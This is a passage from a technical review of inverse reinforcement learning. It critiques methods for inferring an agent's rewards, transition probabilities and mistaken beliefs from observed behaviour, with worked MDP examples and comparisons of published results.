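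Dong and Wang say that step 3 is quick because the remaining problem is a linear programme. This is true when the rewards are the only unknowns and the penalty is ‖R‖₁, because the optimality condition is linear in R once the policy and the transitions are fixed. But their reward experiment uses ‖R‖₀, which is not linear, so a solver would need extra binary variables.

The effect of an unknown transition probability depends on whether Π takes the action in question. Suppose we don't know where "right" leads from some square, and Π goes up from that square. The unknown probabilities then don't affect the value of Π. They appear only in the comparison between "up" and "right" in that square, which is linear in them.

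If Π goes right in that square, the unknown numbers are inside the inverse in the optimality condition, so the values depend on them non-linearly. With only one unknown row and known rewards, we can still use a linear programme. Every state's value is a ratio of two linear expressions in the unknown row, with the same positive denominator for all states, so multiplying by the denominator removes the fractions. For example, if "switch" works with probability q in the two-state world, the value of A is 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q) and the value of B is 10. The condition that B is worth at least as much as A becomes 1 + 9q ≥ 9q, which is linear and true for every q.

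This trick fails when two or more unknown rows lie on the policy's path, because the denominator then contains products of unknowns. It also fails if the rewards are unknown. In these cases a linear programming solver is not enough, and a general-purpose solver may miss a solution that exists, which would lead the algorithm to reject a policy that fits.

### Results on the 5 × 5 grid

The first experiment uses the 5 × 5 grid of the blocked-square puzzle, with its 30 percent chance of a random move, but only the state task has a blocked square. Dong and Wang took an optimal policy that never goes down, and planted between zero and four noisy states by making the agent go down in the first squares of the bottom row. They then hid one or two parts of the MDP and ran the algorithm:

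| Task | What the observer doesn't know | Error with 0–3 noisy states | Error with 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | All 25 rewards | 0 | 0.0035 |
| Transitions | Two entries in the row for "right" from square 2 | 0 | 0 |
| State | Which of two neighbouring squares is blocked | 0 | 0 |
| Action | Whether the fourth action is "right" or "up and right" | 0 | 0 |
| Reward and action | Both of the above | 0 | 0.0035 |

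For rewards, the error is the average absolute difference per square. In every case the algorithm also recovered an optimal policy.

These high scores came from easy tests. The state and action tasks each have only two candidates, so a guess would be right half the time. In the action task, the agent's moves also give strong evidence. If the agent could move diagonally, it would normally do so in every square away from the top and right edges. Any such square where it goes up instead is evidence against the diagonal move.

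The planted errors are also easy to recognize because they are all moves into the bottom wall, made from adjacent squares at the far end of the grid from the goal. Dong and Wang tried one arrangement for each number of errors. Errors scattered at random would have been a harder test, as would errors that all led towards another square and so suggested a different goal.

The reward task is harder because it has 25 unknown numbers, but the true reward is non-zero in only one square, and the ‖R‖₀ penalty favours such rewards. The agent heads for the rewarded square, so most of the arrows indicate which square it is. Neither the arrows nor the penalty depends on the size of the reward, so something else must have set it to 1 for the error to be exactly zero. A bound of R_max = 1 could have done this if the solver pushed the reward up to the bound, but Dong and Wang don't explain how they fixed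 the scale.

The exact recovery of the transition probabilities is stranger, because a policy provides only inequalities. The two unknown entries are the chances that an agent going right from square 2 ends up in square 1 or stays in square 2. If slips are equally likely in all four directions, each chance is 0.075. The observer knows the rest of the row, so only the split of the remaining 0.15 between these two entries is unknown.

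Square 2 is closer to the goal than square 1, so "right" becomes better as more of the 0.15 goes to square 2. If the agent goes up from square 2, the observer can infer that "right" is no better than "up", which puts an upper limit on square 2's share. If the agent goes right, the upper limit is on square 1's share. Neither action reveals the exact shares unless the two actions happen to tie. With two or more noisy states, the evidence is weaker still, although the reported error remains zero. The agent then goes down from square 2, and the algorithm can replace this action with "up" or "right" at the same cost.

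One possible explanation is that the true split is in the middle of the possible range. Some solvers return a central point when several solutions score equally well on the objective, and here the central point would be 0.075 for each entry. A starting guess close to the true split would have the same effect.

The error measure could hardly have revealed a failure anyway, because it divides the total error by all 625 entries in the table, although 623 of them are known. Even the worst possible split, with all of the 0.15 in one entry, would give an error of only 0.00024.

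### Results on the continuous grid

In the second experiment, the agent moves around a square with sides of length 1. Each action moves it 0.2 in one of the four directions, plus a random shift of up to 0.1 along each axis. The reward is 1 in the upper-right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.8, and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ is 0.9. Dong and Wang divided the square into a grid and estimated the transition probabilities from 1,000 simulated moves for each state and action. Only the reward was unknown. They represented it as a weighted sum of evenly spaced bell-shaped functions, and the algorithm had to find the weights.

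The average absolute error per grid square was:

| Grid | Bell-shaped functions | 0 noisy states | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 25 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1563 | 0.1571 |
| 20 × 20 | 100 | 0.0955 | 0.1125 | 0.1169 | 0.1285 | 0.1383 |
| 30 × 30 | 225 | 0.0799 | 0.0915 | 0.0962 | 0.1005 | 0.1074 |

A reward of zero everywhere would have a lower average error than all of these estimates. On the coarsest grid, 4 of the 100 squares have a true reward of 1, as do 16 of 400 on the next grid and 36 of 900 on the finest. That is 4 percent of the squares on each grid, so the zero reward has an average error of 0.04. The reported estimates have from two to nearly four times this error.

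The estimates may still be useful. A zero reward contains no information about what the agent wants, whereas Dong and Wang judge that the estimates they plot match the structure of the true reward. The problem is that the error measure has little to do with behaviour. If we double the true reward, the agent behaves as before, but the error is 0.04, the same as for the zero reward. If we add 0.1 to the true reward in every square, the behaviour is again unchanged, but the error is 0.1. It would have been more useful to work out the optimal policy for each estimated reward and report that policy's value gap under the true reward. Without this, we can't tell from the table whether any of the 15 estimates would lead an agent to the corner.

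Dong and Wang argue that finer grids give better estimates because a few noisy states then make up a smaller share of the policy. But the error also halves from the coarsest grid to the finest when there are no noisy states. The number of bell-shaped functions also rises from 25 to 225, and more functions can fit a square region with sharp edges more closely. Four errors make up the largest share of the policy on the coarsest grid, yet adding them there barely changes the result. The error on that grid probably comes mostly from the shape of the functions.

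### Other ways to search

When the rewards are known and the missing part comes from a short list, as in the state and action tasks, we can solve the MDP once for each candidate and mark the optimal actions in every state, instead of searching over policies. Choosing any marked action in each state gives an optimal policy, so the distance from the observed policy to the nearest optimal one is √(2k), where k is the number of states whose observed action is not marked. On the 5 × 5 grid with two candidates, solving two MDPs gives the same answer as checking 3.2 million policies against both candidates, and doesn't require choosing a threshold.

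If the rewards are unknown but the transitions are known, the observer can use the mixed-integer version of the programme, which has 100 binary variables on the 5 × 5 grid. The noise threshold becomes a single linear constraint on the number of changed states. The solver discards groups of policies once it can prove that none of them beats the best policy found so far.

Shahmoradi and Lee (2019), in *Quantile Inverse Optimization*, similarly use binary variables to infer the costs in a linear programme from many observed decisions, some of which are outliers. Each decision has a binary variable that determines whether the inferred costs must explain it. The observer sets the fraction of decisions that must be optimal to within a given tolerance, which plays the same role as η. Without these variables, in one of their examples, small shifts in two of four observations rotate the inferred cost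 vector by 90 degrees. They prove that their full problem is NP-hard, and solve it by breaking it into many smaller mixed-integer programmes.

Exact methods can still be slow. In *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, Bodur, Chan and Zhu (2020) study agents whose decisions must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. Their algorithm proposes a set of costs and searches for a decision that beats the observed one under those costs. If it finds one, it adds a constraint that rules the costs out. It searches near the observed decision first, and widens the search only when it finds nothing there. They tested several versions on problems from a standard benchmark library, including 83 that no version solved.

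Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, accept costs that make the observed decision nearly optimal. Their two models took less than half a second on average over 177 instances. For 95 percent of the instances, at least one of the models found costs under which the decision was within 1 percent of optimal. Checking that a policy is optimal is easier in an MDP, because it takes only one inequality for each state and action.

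*Percentile and inverse optimization in Markov decision processes* (Ghatrani, 2021) compares an exact method with two local searches for finding unknown transition probabilities. The rewards and the policy are given, and the aim is to find transition probabilities that make the policy optimal by reducing its duality gap to zero. For an MDP with 25 states, the exact method may have to solve 2⁵⁰ linear programmes in every iteration. The better of the local searches, sequential linear programming, alternates between two linear programmes. One fixes the transition probabilities and solves for the state values and the visits. The other replaces each product of unknowns with a linear approximation around the current solution and solves for new transition probabilities.

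This local search reached a gap of zero in all 80 random MDPs with 10 to 25 states, while the other two methods usually ran out of time. It was less reliable when the transitions had to follow a set pattern. In a problem about when to replace ageing equipment, it reduced the gap by 85 to 95 percent on average, even though Ghatrani had chosen policies for which a gap of zero was possible. For an agent that makes mistakes, we couldn't tell whether a remaining gap came from the agent or the search.

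We could also replace the hard optimality constraints with a likelihood. Mistakes then lower the score of an explanation without ruling it out, so we don't have to decide in advance which states are noisy. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compares the two approaches on a grid with 25 states and four actions, where the rewards are known and the transitions have to be estimated from five short episodes. The paper's own method uses hard constraints, which require every action the agent took to be better than every action it didn't take by at least a set amount. Among the transition probabilities that satisfy these constraints, the method looks for those closest to the observed frequencies. To keep the constraints linear, it calculates the state values from the previous estimate and repeats the process.

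The hard constraints took 0.32 seconds and the likelihood took 117 seconds. The likelihood's estimates violated about three of the constraints on average, but the policies based on the two estimates chose the best action about equally often, in 56 and 55 percent of states. On random MDPs with 15 states, the policies based on the hard constraints chose the best action in 58 percent of states, compared with 38 percent for the likelihood.

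These results favour hard constraints, but Benac and colleagues assume that the agent never takes an action much worse than the best one. If we gave their method Dong and Wang's planted errors, it would treat walking into the wall as a good move and look for transition probabilities that justify it. A likelihood would tolerate such errors better. It would also better handle the agent that always switches between A and B. No difference in rewards predicts this agent's moves better than guessing, so the observer would conclude that the agent is indifferent. Algorithm 1 with a margin instead picks A or B depending on the order we list them in.

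## Inferring transitions when the agent's goals are known

Suppose the observer knows the agent's rewards but not where its actions lead. In the two-state world with rewards of 0 in A and 1 in B, γ = 0.9 and σ = 1, a soft-optimal agent in A chooses "switch" 71 percent of the time if it thinks the action always works, and 62 percent of the time if it thinks the action works one time in ten. An observer who sees the agent choose "switch" 62 percent of the time can infer that it believes in a success rate of one in ten. That belief may be wrong. If "switch" actually works every time, the success rate recorded from the resulting states would be 100 percent.

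Inferring the real transitions is thus a different problem from inferring the transitions the agent believes in. The agent's choices depend only on what it believes, so to learn the real transitions from those choices, the observer has to assume that the agent's beliefs are accurate enough, usually by assuming that the agent performs well.

Beliefs can be hard to measure even when the observer knows σ. An agent that thinks the switch works half the time leaves A 69.4 percent of the time, only 1.7 percentage points less than an agent that trusts the switch completely. The observer would need roughly 3,000 choices to tell the two agents apart.

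### What an expert avoids

Hospital records contain little direct evidence about treatments that doctors avoid, so Benac and colleagues treat the avoidance itself as evidence. They assume that the rewards are known and that the expert is near-optimal under the real transitions. They then work out what effects the rejected actions would need to have for the expert to be right to reject them. Their method uses hard constraints, which ran much faster than using a likelihood.

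In the two-state world, suppose an expert always switches from A, lands in B and stays there, so the observer has no data on staying in A. Let x be the unknown chance that "stay" leads from A to B. Switching from A is worth 9, and staying once before switching is worth 0.9 × (10x + 9(1 − x)) = 8.1 + 0.9x. If we assume that rejected actions are worth at least ε = 0.6 less than the chosen one, then 0.9(1 − x) ≥ 0.6, so x is at most 1/3. Without this assumption, the usual estimate for an action with no data would be x = ½.

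The full method also requires that the actions the expert took in a state have values within ε of each other. This requirement is meant to fit clinicians, who often consider several treatments equally reasonable.

Each comparison restricts only the average value of the next states. In a grid with 25 squares, an unobserved action has 24 free probabilities, and very different sets of probabilities can give the same average. In an intensive care example from Benac and colleagues, no clinician in the data gave intravenous treatment to patients in a particular state. Their estimate of the treatment's effect in that state stayed nearly uniform over the next states. The likelihood method put all the probability on one next state, which they consider unrealistic.

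The method also assumes that the expert rejected every action missing from the data for a visited state, although the expert may not have visited that state often enough to try all the good ones. This is a real risk with five episodes of 15 steps, particularly as the simulated expert had several acceptable actions in about 40 percent of states. An earlier version, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023), avoided the problem by giving the observer the expert's complete policy.

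On the 25-state grid, policies based on observed frequencies alone chose the best action in 31 percent of states, compared with 56 percent for the constrained estimate and 64 percent for a Bayesian version. The Bayesian version draws many transition tables that satisfy the constraints and averages the resulting policies. Nearly all freely drawn tables would violate a constraint, so the sampler bounces off the boundary whenever it is about to violate one, but it still took four hours.

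Benac and colleagues also tested the method on records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Their policies chose an acceptable treatment in every state, compared with 56 percent of states for policies based on the likelihood and 52 percent for those based on the frequencies. But nobody knows the true transitions for these patients, so "acceptable" presumably means what the clinicians did. If so, the 100 percent result only confirms that the constraints held, since they force the policy to match the clinicians' choices. It is not evidence that patients would do better.

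A deeper problem arises if the clinicians share a mistaken belief. Suppose they all avoid a useful drug because they think it is harmful. The inferred transitions would then wrongly show the drug harming patients.

### Queries that measure a probability

An observer who can give the agent new goals can estimate the transition probabilities instead of only deriving inequalities that constrain them. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent's responses to such goals determine the real transition probabilities to within a known error.

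A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach A, press 'switch', land in B", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent can be given any goal and tries to maximize the chance of achieving it, so there are no rewards or discounting. It has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible chance is 80 percent and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60 percent of the time.

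Suppose that "switch" really works in A with probability 0.7, and that the agent starts in B. The observer sets a goal that the agent can achieve in either of two ways:

- press "switch" first, and then have at most k of ten attempts to switch from A succeed;
- press "stay" first, and then have more than k of the ten attempts succeed.

The agent has to make all ten attempts either way, returning to A after each success. It can't influence how many succeed, so all it can do is bet on the more likely result with its first press.

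| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Optimal first press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | stay |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | stay |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | switch |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | switch |

The observer raises k until the agent's first press changes. Here this happens at k = 7, so the observer estimates the probability as 7/10. An optimal agent would change its first press at k = 7 for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, and more attempts would narrow this range.

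An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 might switch bets anywhere from k = 6 to k = 8, so the estimate would be between 0.6 and 0.8. At k = 6, for example, it could wrongly bet on "at most 6", because that bet's 35 percent chance of winning is more than half of the other bet's 65 percent.

For a real probability P, Richens and colleagues' general bound on the error is

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

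With P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1. Each attempt adds two subgoals (pressing the button and getting the result) and the first press adds one, so a depth of 51 means 25 attempts.

The bound comes from the spread of a binomial distribution. In N attempts, the number of successes has a standard deviation of √(NP(1 − P)). The agent would exceed its failure rate if either side of the point where it changes its bet were too unlikely. By a version of Chebyshev's inequality, that point therefore lies within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the mean. Dividing by N and substituting (n − 1)/2 for N gives the formula.

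The bound is looser than necessary for an optimal agent, which changes its bet at the median. The median is always within 1 of the mean, so 25 attempts give an error of at most 0.04. The bound is also surprisingly strong for a poor agent, since a failure rate of 0.99 makes it only ten times as large, and a hundred times as many attempts offset this. An agent with even a hundredth of the best possible success rate on such deep goals must therefore be acting on accurate probabilities.

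The bound is weak for rare events. If P = 0.001 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.006, six times P. An agent can therefore meet this standard of competence and still ignore an accident with a probability of one in a thousand.

### Why one-step goals are not enough

Suppose the agent is in A and the observer asks only that it be in B at the next step. The agent presses whichever button is more likely to take it there. If it presses "switch", the observer learns only that "switch" is at least as likely as "stay" to lead to B. The two probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.02 and 0.01.

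Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices under such goals put no bound on any single transition probability. They consider a world where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1. The choices do rank the actions, which would help an observer who already knew the effects of one of them.

Goals with repeated attempts work because the agent compares an event with its opposite. The probabilities of "at most k" and "more than k" add up to one, so the agent's preference shows which of them is above one half. With a one-step goal, the agent compares two unknown probabilities that are unrelated to each other.

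### Testing the queries

This approach takes many queries, and the goals they use are long. The 5 × 5 grid has 2,500 transition probabilities, and finding each one from 25 attempts takes about five queries if the observer halves the range of k with each query. Writing out one of these goals in full means listing 2²⁵, or about 34 million, sequences of successes and failures.

In their experiment, Richens and colleagues therefore used a simpler query that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. With P = 0.7, ten successes in a row have a 2.8 percent chance. An optimal agent would rather bet on two failures in a row (9 percent), but not on three (2.7 percent). The observer assumes the two bets would be equally likely to win at about two and a half failures, and solves P¹⁰ = (1 − P)^2.5 to estimate P as 0.72.

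They tested this on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from a random walk and then planned the best response to every goal. The observer saw only the responses. The average errors, over ten agents for each length of walk, included:

| Goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
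|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The estimates were still accurate because the agents did well on average.

Most of the remaining error seems to come from the agents' own beliefs. A walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations of each state-action pair. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its observed frequency is off by about 0.03 on average with 100 observations and about 0.07 with 20. These figures nearly match the last row of the table. The queries appear to have recovered the agents' beliefs almost exactly, and those beliefs were close to the truth when the agents had enough experience.

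The observer can aim to recover the agent's own model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that the same queries recover this model, with the same error bound, if the agent is near-optimal as judged by that model. Their result assumes less about the agent than Savage's theorem, which requires a complete ranking of acts.

The agent's answers alone don't show whether the observer has found the real transition probability or only the agent's belief about it. Suppose the agent believes that "switch" works half the time, when the real probability is 0.7. It changes its bet at k = 5, so the observer estimates 0.5. To discover the error, the observer has to watch the agent try to achieve the goal. The agent's bet on "at most 5" has a 15 percent chance of success, while the alternative has 85 percent, so its failure rate on this goal is at least 0.82.

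These agents planned with an explicit table of probabilities, which makes them an easy case. Querying agents that had learned to follow instructions without building such a table would have been more informative, since the theorem covers them too.

### Agents that know only part of the world

A single failure rate for all goals is a strong assumption. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that for any agent with a fixed non-optimal policy, and any failure rate below 1, some sufficiently deep goal makes the agent exceed that rate. Small disadvantages compound over repeated tasks. If an agent's chance of success in each round is 1 percent below the best possible, its chance of succeeding in all of 100 rounds is 63 percent below the best possible. Richens and colleagues' theorem still holds because it fixes a maximum depth. But the observer can't keep gaining accuracy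 from deeper goals unless the agent's failure rate stays low on them.

Lu and colleagues instead assess each transition separately. Their queries compare two outcomes of N attempts, exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. The second outcome is more likely when the transition probability P is above (r + 1)/(N + 1), so an optimal agent's answers place P in one of N + 1 equal intervals. With ten attempts and P = 0.7, the interval runs from 0.64 to 0.73, and the estimate is its midpoint, 0.68.

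For failure rates below 0.5, they prove an error bound of

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

In their example with N = 100, this bound is 0.67 percent, compared with the 5.31 percent they give for Richens and colleagues' bound. The comparison is slightly unfair because N counts attempts in the newer algorithm, while n counts subgoals in the older formula. A hundred attempts correspond to a depth of n = 201, which lowers the older bound to about 3.7 percent.

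The new bound is worse for less capable agents, because its second term doesn't shrink with more attempts. With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, it never falls below 0.083, while the older bound falls below that at depths above 91. The finer queries are also more sensitive to mistakes. Exactly 50 and exactly 51 successes in 100 attempts are almost equally likely, so an agent can get the comparison wrong and still do almost as well.

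A bigger limitation for our purposes is that Lu and colleagues' algorithm needs the real probability, or a good estimate of it, as an input. It certifies a transition if the real probability is consistent with the agent's answers. This helps check what an agent knows, but it can't help an observer who doesn't know the transitions.

They ran the check in a maze with 625 squares. When they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the check, the agent often got stuck in loops. The certified transitions also had smaller errors than the others, but this is partly because the check removes transitions where the answers disagree with the truth.

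### Inferring mistaken beliefs from demonstrations

People make mistakes that look strange until we know what they expected to happen. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer the transitions a person believes in from their actions on tasks with known rewards. The demonstrations they fit contain only states and actions, because what actually happened after an action is not evidence of what the person expected.

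Their algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, assumes that the person is soft-optimal under the believed transitions T. It fits a separate set of action values Qᵢ for each task i, and one T for all the tasks. The action values have to explain the person's choices, and they also have to satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The amount by which they violate that equation is

Bᵢ(s,a) = Qᵢ(s,a) − Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [Rᵢ(s,a,s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

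Ideally, the algorithm would maximize the likelihood of the choices while keeping every Bᵢ(s,a) at zero. Reddy and colleagues replace this requirement with a penalty and

minimize − Σᵢ Σ log πᵢ(a|s) + (ρ/2) Σᵢ Σ_s,a Bᵢ(s,a)²

The second sum in the first term runs over the demonstrated actions, and πᵢ is the soft-optimal policy for Qᵢ. The penalty links choices to beliefs. Without it, the algorithm could pick action values that fit the choices perfectly but are unrelated to T. If the weight ρ is too small, the algorithm can still pick action values that are partly inconsistent with T.

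With continuous states, the algorithm can't add up the penalty over all of them, so it uses a random sample of states. It also assumes that the person expects each action to have one definite result, which removes the sum over next states.

A single task is not enough to infer which transitions a person expects. If they are trying to reach the upper-right corner of a grid and press "left", the algorithm can explain the press by assuming they expected it to take them straight to the corner, and it can explain every other move the same way. This explanation fails if they also press "left" from the same square when trying to reach a second target, because the same press would have to lead straight to both targets.

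Reddy and colleagues' other remedy is to assume that the person has only mixed up the actions. They call this the action-intent prior:

T(s′|s,a) = Σ_b P(s′|s,b) f(b|s,a)

P is the real transition probability, and f(b|s,a) is the probability that someone who presses a in state s intends the effect of b. On a 5 × 5 grid with four actions, estimating f instead of all the transition probabilities reduces the unknowns from 2,400 to 300, or to 12 if f is the same in every square. But the observer has to know the real transitions, and the prior rules out the possibility that the person believes in an effect that no action has.

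In one simulation, the user moved around a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled controls, so that "left" might move them down. Each of the 49 squares served as a target, with 1,000 demonstrations per target. The estimated beliefs became more accurate as the algorithm used more targets. The action-intent prior helped when the scrambling was the same in every square, but had mixed effects when the scrambling varied between squares.

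In a second simulation, the arrow keys changed an object's velocity, but the simulated user believed that they moved it directly and that it had no inertia. The user overshot the target or oscillated around it. The algorithm correctly inferred the user's beliefs from these failures, including the belief that the object had no inertia. The test favoured the algorithm, because the simulated user had exactly the kind of beliefs and noise that the algorithm assumes.

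### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues then tried the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each of the nine possible landing sites was a separate task. The algorithm searched 100 random settings of the game's physics to find the settings under which the players' actions made the most sense. The result implied that the players were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

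They used this result to help the players. Each time a player pressed a button, the system worked out where the press would have taken the spacecraft in the slower game, then chose the action that would come closest to that outcome in the real one. It did not need to know which landing site the player was aiming for.

Each player completed 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the study varied the order to account for people improving with practice.

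 Players landed successfully more often with assistance (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 126.33), and both differences were far larger than chance would explain. They also went from 18 actions per minute to 84. Their average ratings of some statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 7 for "strongly agree", were:

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
|---|---|---|
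| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |

The study shows that the assistance worked, but it is weaker evidence about what the players believed. The assistance also cut the spacecraft's average speed by 30 percent, which would help most beginners whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues compared it only with no assistance, not with another way of slowing the spacecraft. A player with accurate beliefs and slow reactions might also look like someone who expects a slower game. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

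The method also depends on the players having the reward that the observer assumes. In Lunar Lander, the assumed reward included penalties for speed and tilt. If a player didn't mind tilting, the algorithm would have to attribute the tilt to a mistaken belief.

### A goal fixed by the rules

An observer can be more confident about the agents' goal in professional tennis. The study of servers' beliefs uses winning the game as the reward, and few people would dispute that players want to win.

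The score also changes how much each point matters. Suppose a server wins 60 percent of points, and so has a 69 percent chance of winning the game from deuce. At 40–30, the server's chance of winning the game is 100 percent after winning the next point and 69 percent after losing it. At 30–40, those chances are 69 percent and 0. If the server thinks that serving wide adds 5 percentage points to the chance of winning the next point, it adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of winning the game at 40–30 and 3.5 at 30–40. A soft-optimal server would therefore favour the wide serve more strongly when behind.

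The observer still has to separate the size of the believed advantage from the noise in the choices. But the observer can also compare the inferred beliefs with match records of how often each kind of serve wins the point. This comparison needs some care, because receivers adapt to servers who become predictable.

### What each method demands

The methods need very different kinds of access to the agent:

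| Method | What it recovers | Goals | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benac and colleagues' constraints | Real transitions | One known reward | A near-optimal expert and a tolerance ε |
| Richens and colleagues' queries | Real transitions, or believed ones if the agent is near-optimal by its own model | Many goals, chosen by the observer | An agent that accepts any goal |
| Lu and colleagues' check | Whether the agent knows a given real transition | Many goals, chosen by the observer | The real probability or a good estimate |
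| Inverse soft Q-learning | Believed transitions | Several tasks with known rewards | Soft-optimal choices; the real transitions too, for the action-intent prior |

An observer could also infer transitions without knowing the agent's goals. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) train a transition model on judgements of which of two simulated sequences is more realistic. They propose that people make these judgements, but in their tests of learning from scratch, a program that knew the true transitions made them.

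Dong and Wang's observer has one policy for one task, so it can use nothing in the table except constraints like those of Benac and colleagues. These constraints yield only inequalities, which are sometimes uninformative. In the two-state world, for example, an exactly optimal agent goes to B for every believed success rate q above zero, so watching it for longer would not narrow q further.

A small change to the task would reveal more about how reliable the agent believes the switch is. Suppose the observer offers the agent in A a single payment to stop playing. The agent accepts if the payment is more than 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q), the value it places on being in A, where q is the probability it assigns to the switch working. If it refuses 4.7 and accepts 8.2, it must believe that the switch works between about 10 and 50 percent of the time. Further offers would narrow the range, even though the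 agent never chooses randomly.

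## Inferring rewards and transitions together

An observer who doesn't know the agent's rewards usually fits them by assuming that the agent knows the real transitions. For example, the soft-optimal agent leaves A 62 percent of the time because it thinks "switch" works one time in ten. If "switch" in fact always works, the observer infers a reward difference of 0.53 instead of 1.

The alternative is to estimate the rewards and the transitions together. This is harder because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour, so it helps to know first how much error a wrong transition model causes.

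### The cost of a wrong transition model

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies an expert and a learner whose environments differ only in their transitions. For example, a self-driving car might learn from someone driving a different model of car. Given how often the expert visits each state, the learner looks for a reward under which a soft-optimal agent in the learner's own environment would visit each state as often as the expert does.

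To measure the mismatch, take each state and action, add up the absolute differences between the two sets of next-state probabilities, and let d be the largest of these sums. Moving one percentage point of probability from one next state to another gives d = 0.02. Let V₁ be the true value of the policy the learner would get from demonstrations in its own environment, and V₂ the value of the policy it gets from the mismatched ones. Then

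|V₁ − V₂| ≤ γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. With γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, two policies can never differ in value by more than 200, and the bound reaches 200 once a probability is wrong by about one percentage point. With γ = 0.9, it takes an error of 11 points to make the bound useless.

The paper's example has three states. The agent starts at a fork, where one path leads to a good state worth 1 in every later period and the other to a bad state worth −1. Suppose the learner's ground is dry but the expert's is icy, so the expert always chooses the good path but slips into the bad state 10 percent of the time. To match those visits on dry ground, the learner has to choose the bad path deliberately 10 percent of the time. With γ = 0.9, its return is 7.2, instead of the 9 it would get by always choosing the good path.

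This learner treats accidents as choices because it receives only the states the expert visited. If it also received the actions, it could infer that the expert never chose the bad path. Viano and colleagues leave out the actions because the right action in one environment may be wrong in another.

The loss in the example is 1.8, while the bound, which they call tight, is 18. Both grow in proportion to the mismatch, but the loss grows with 1/(1 − γ) and the bound with 1/(1 − γ)².

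Their remedy is to have the learner plan against an imaginary opponent, which takes control with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. If the opponent takes control one time in ten at the fork, those moves account for all the visits to the bad state, and the learner can choose the good path every time. In tests on five grid worlds, the standard method's performance fell as the expert's environment became noisier than the learner's, while the robust method stayed closer to the ideal. The robust method sometimes did slightly worse when the expert's environment had little noise. However, the main comparison shows the best result from four opponent strengths, and an observer who doesn't know the size of the mismatch would have to guess which strength to use.

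### When small errors have large effects

Viano and colleagues measure how well the learner performs, but an observer who wants to know the agent's reward has a weaker guarantee. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved that with the wrong transitions or the wrong discount factor, the inferred reward may not have the same optimal policies as the true one. They presumed that nearly correct assumptions would still lead to similar policies. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that this isn't guaranteed either.

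The distance between two rewards can be defined as 0 if they rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the observer's transitions are even slightly wrong, it is impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. The same is true if the observer's discount factor is slightly wrong, except in worlds where the agent's actions make no difference.

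To see why, suppose the switch works half the time, and the agent knows this. Its reward includes a bet that gains 50 whenever the switch works and loses 50 whenever it fails. The bet is worth nothing on average, so it doesn't affect the agent's behavior. At a success rate of 51 percent, however, the bet would be worth 0.51 × 50 − 0.49 × 50 = 1 per press, as much as a period in B.

We can make the stake as large as we like, or reverse it so that the agent gains when the switch fails. The agent's behaviour stays the same, so an observer who assumes 51 percent infers the same reward in every case. But if we evaluate the true rewards at 51 percent, a large enough bet outweighs the rest of the reward, which then favours pressing "switch" as often as possible, or as rarely as possible if the bet is reversed. These two rewards are nearly 1 apart, so no inferred reward can be much closer than 0.5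 to both. Evaluating the rewards at the real 50 percent doesn't help, because the observer may have inferred a reward that includes a bet fair only at 51 percent.

For the discount factor, we can use a loan instead of a bet. An agent with γ = 0.9 doesn't care whether its reward includes a loan that gives it 900 now and takes back 1,000 in the next period. With γ = 0.89, the loan would be worth 10 to the agent.

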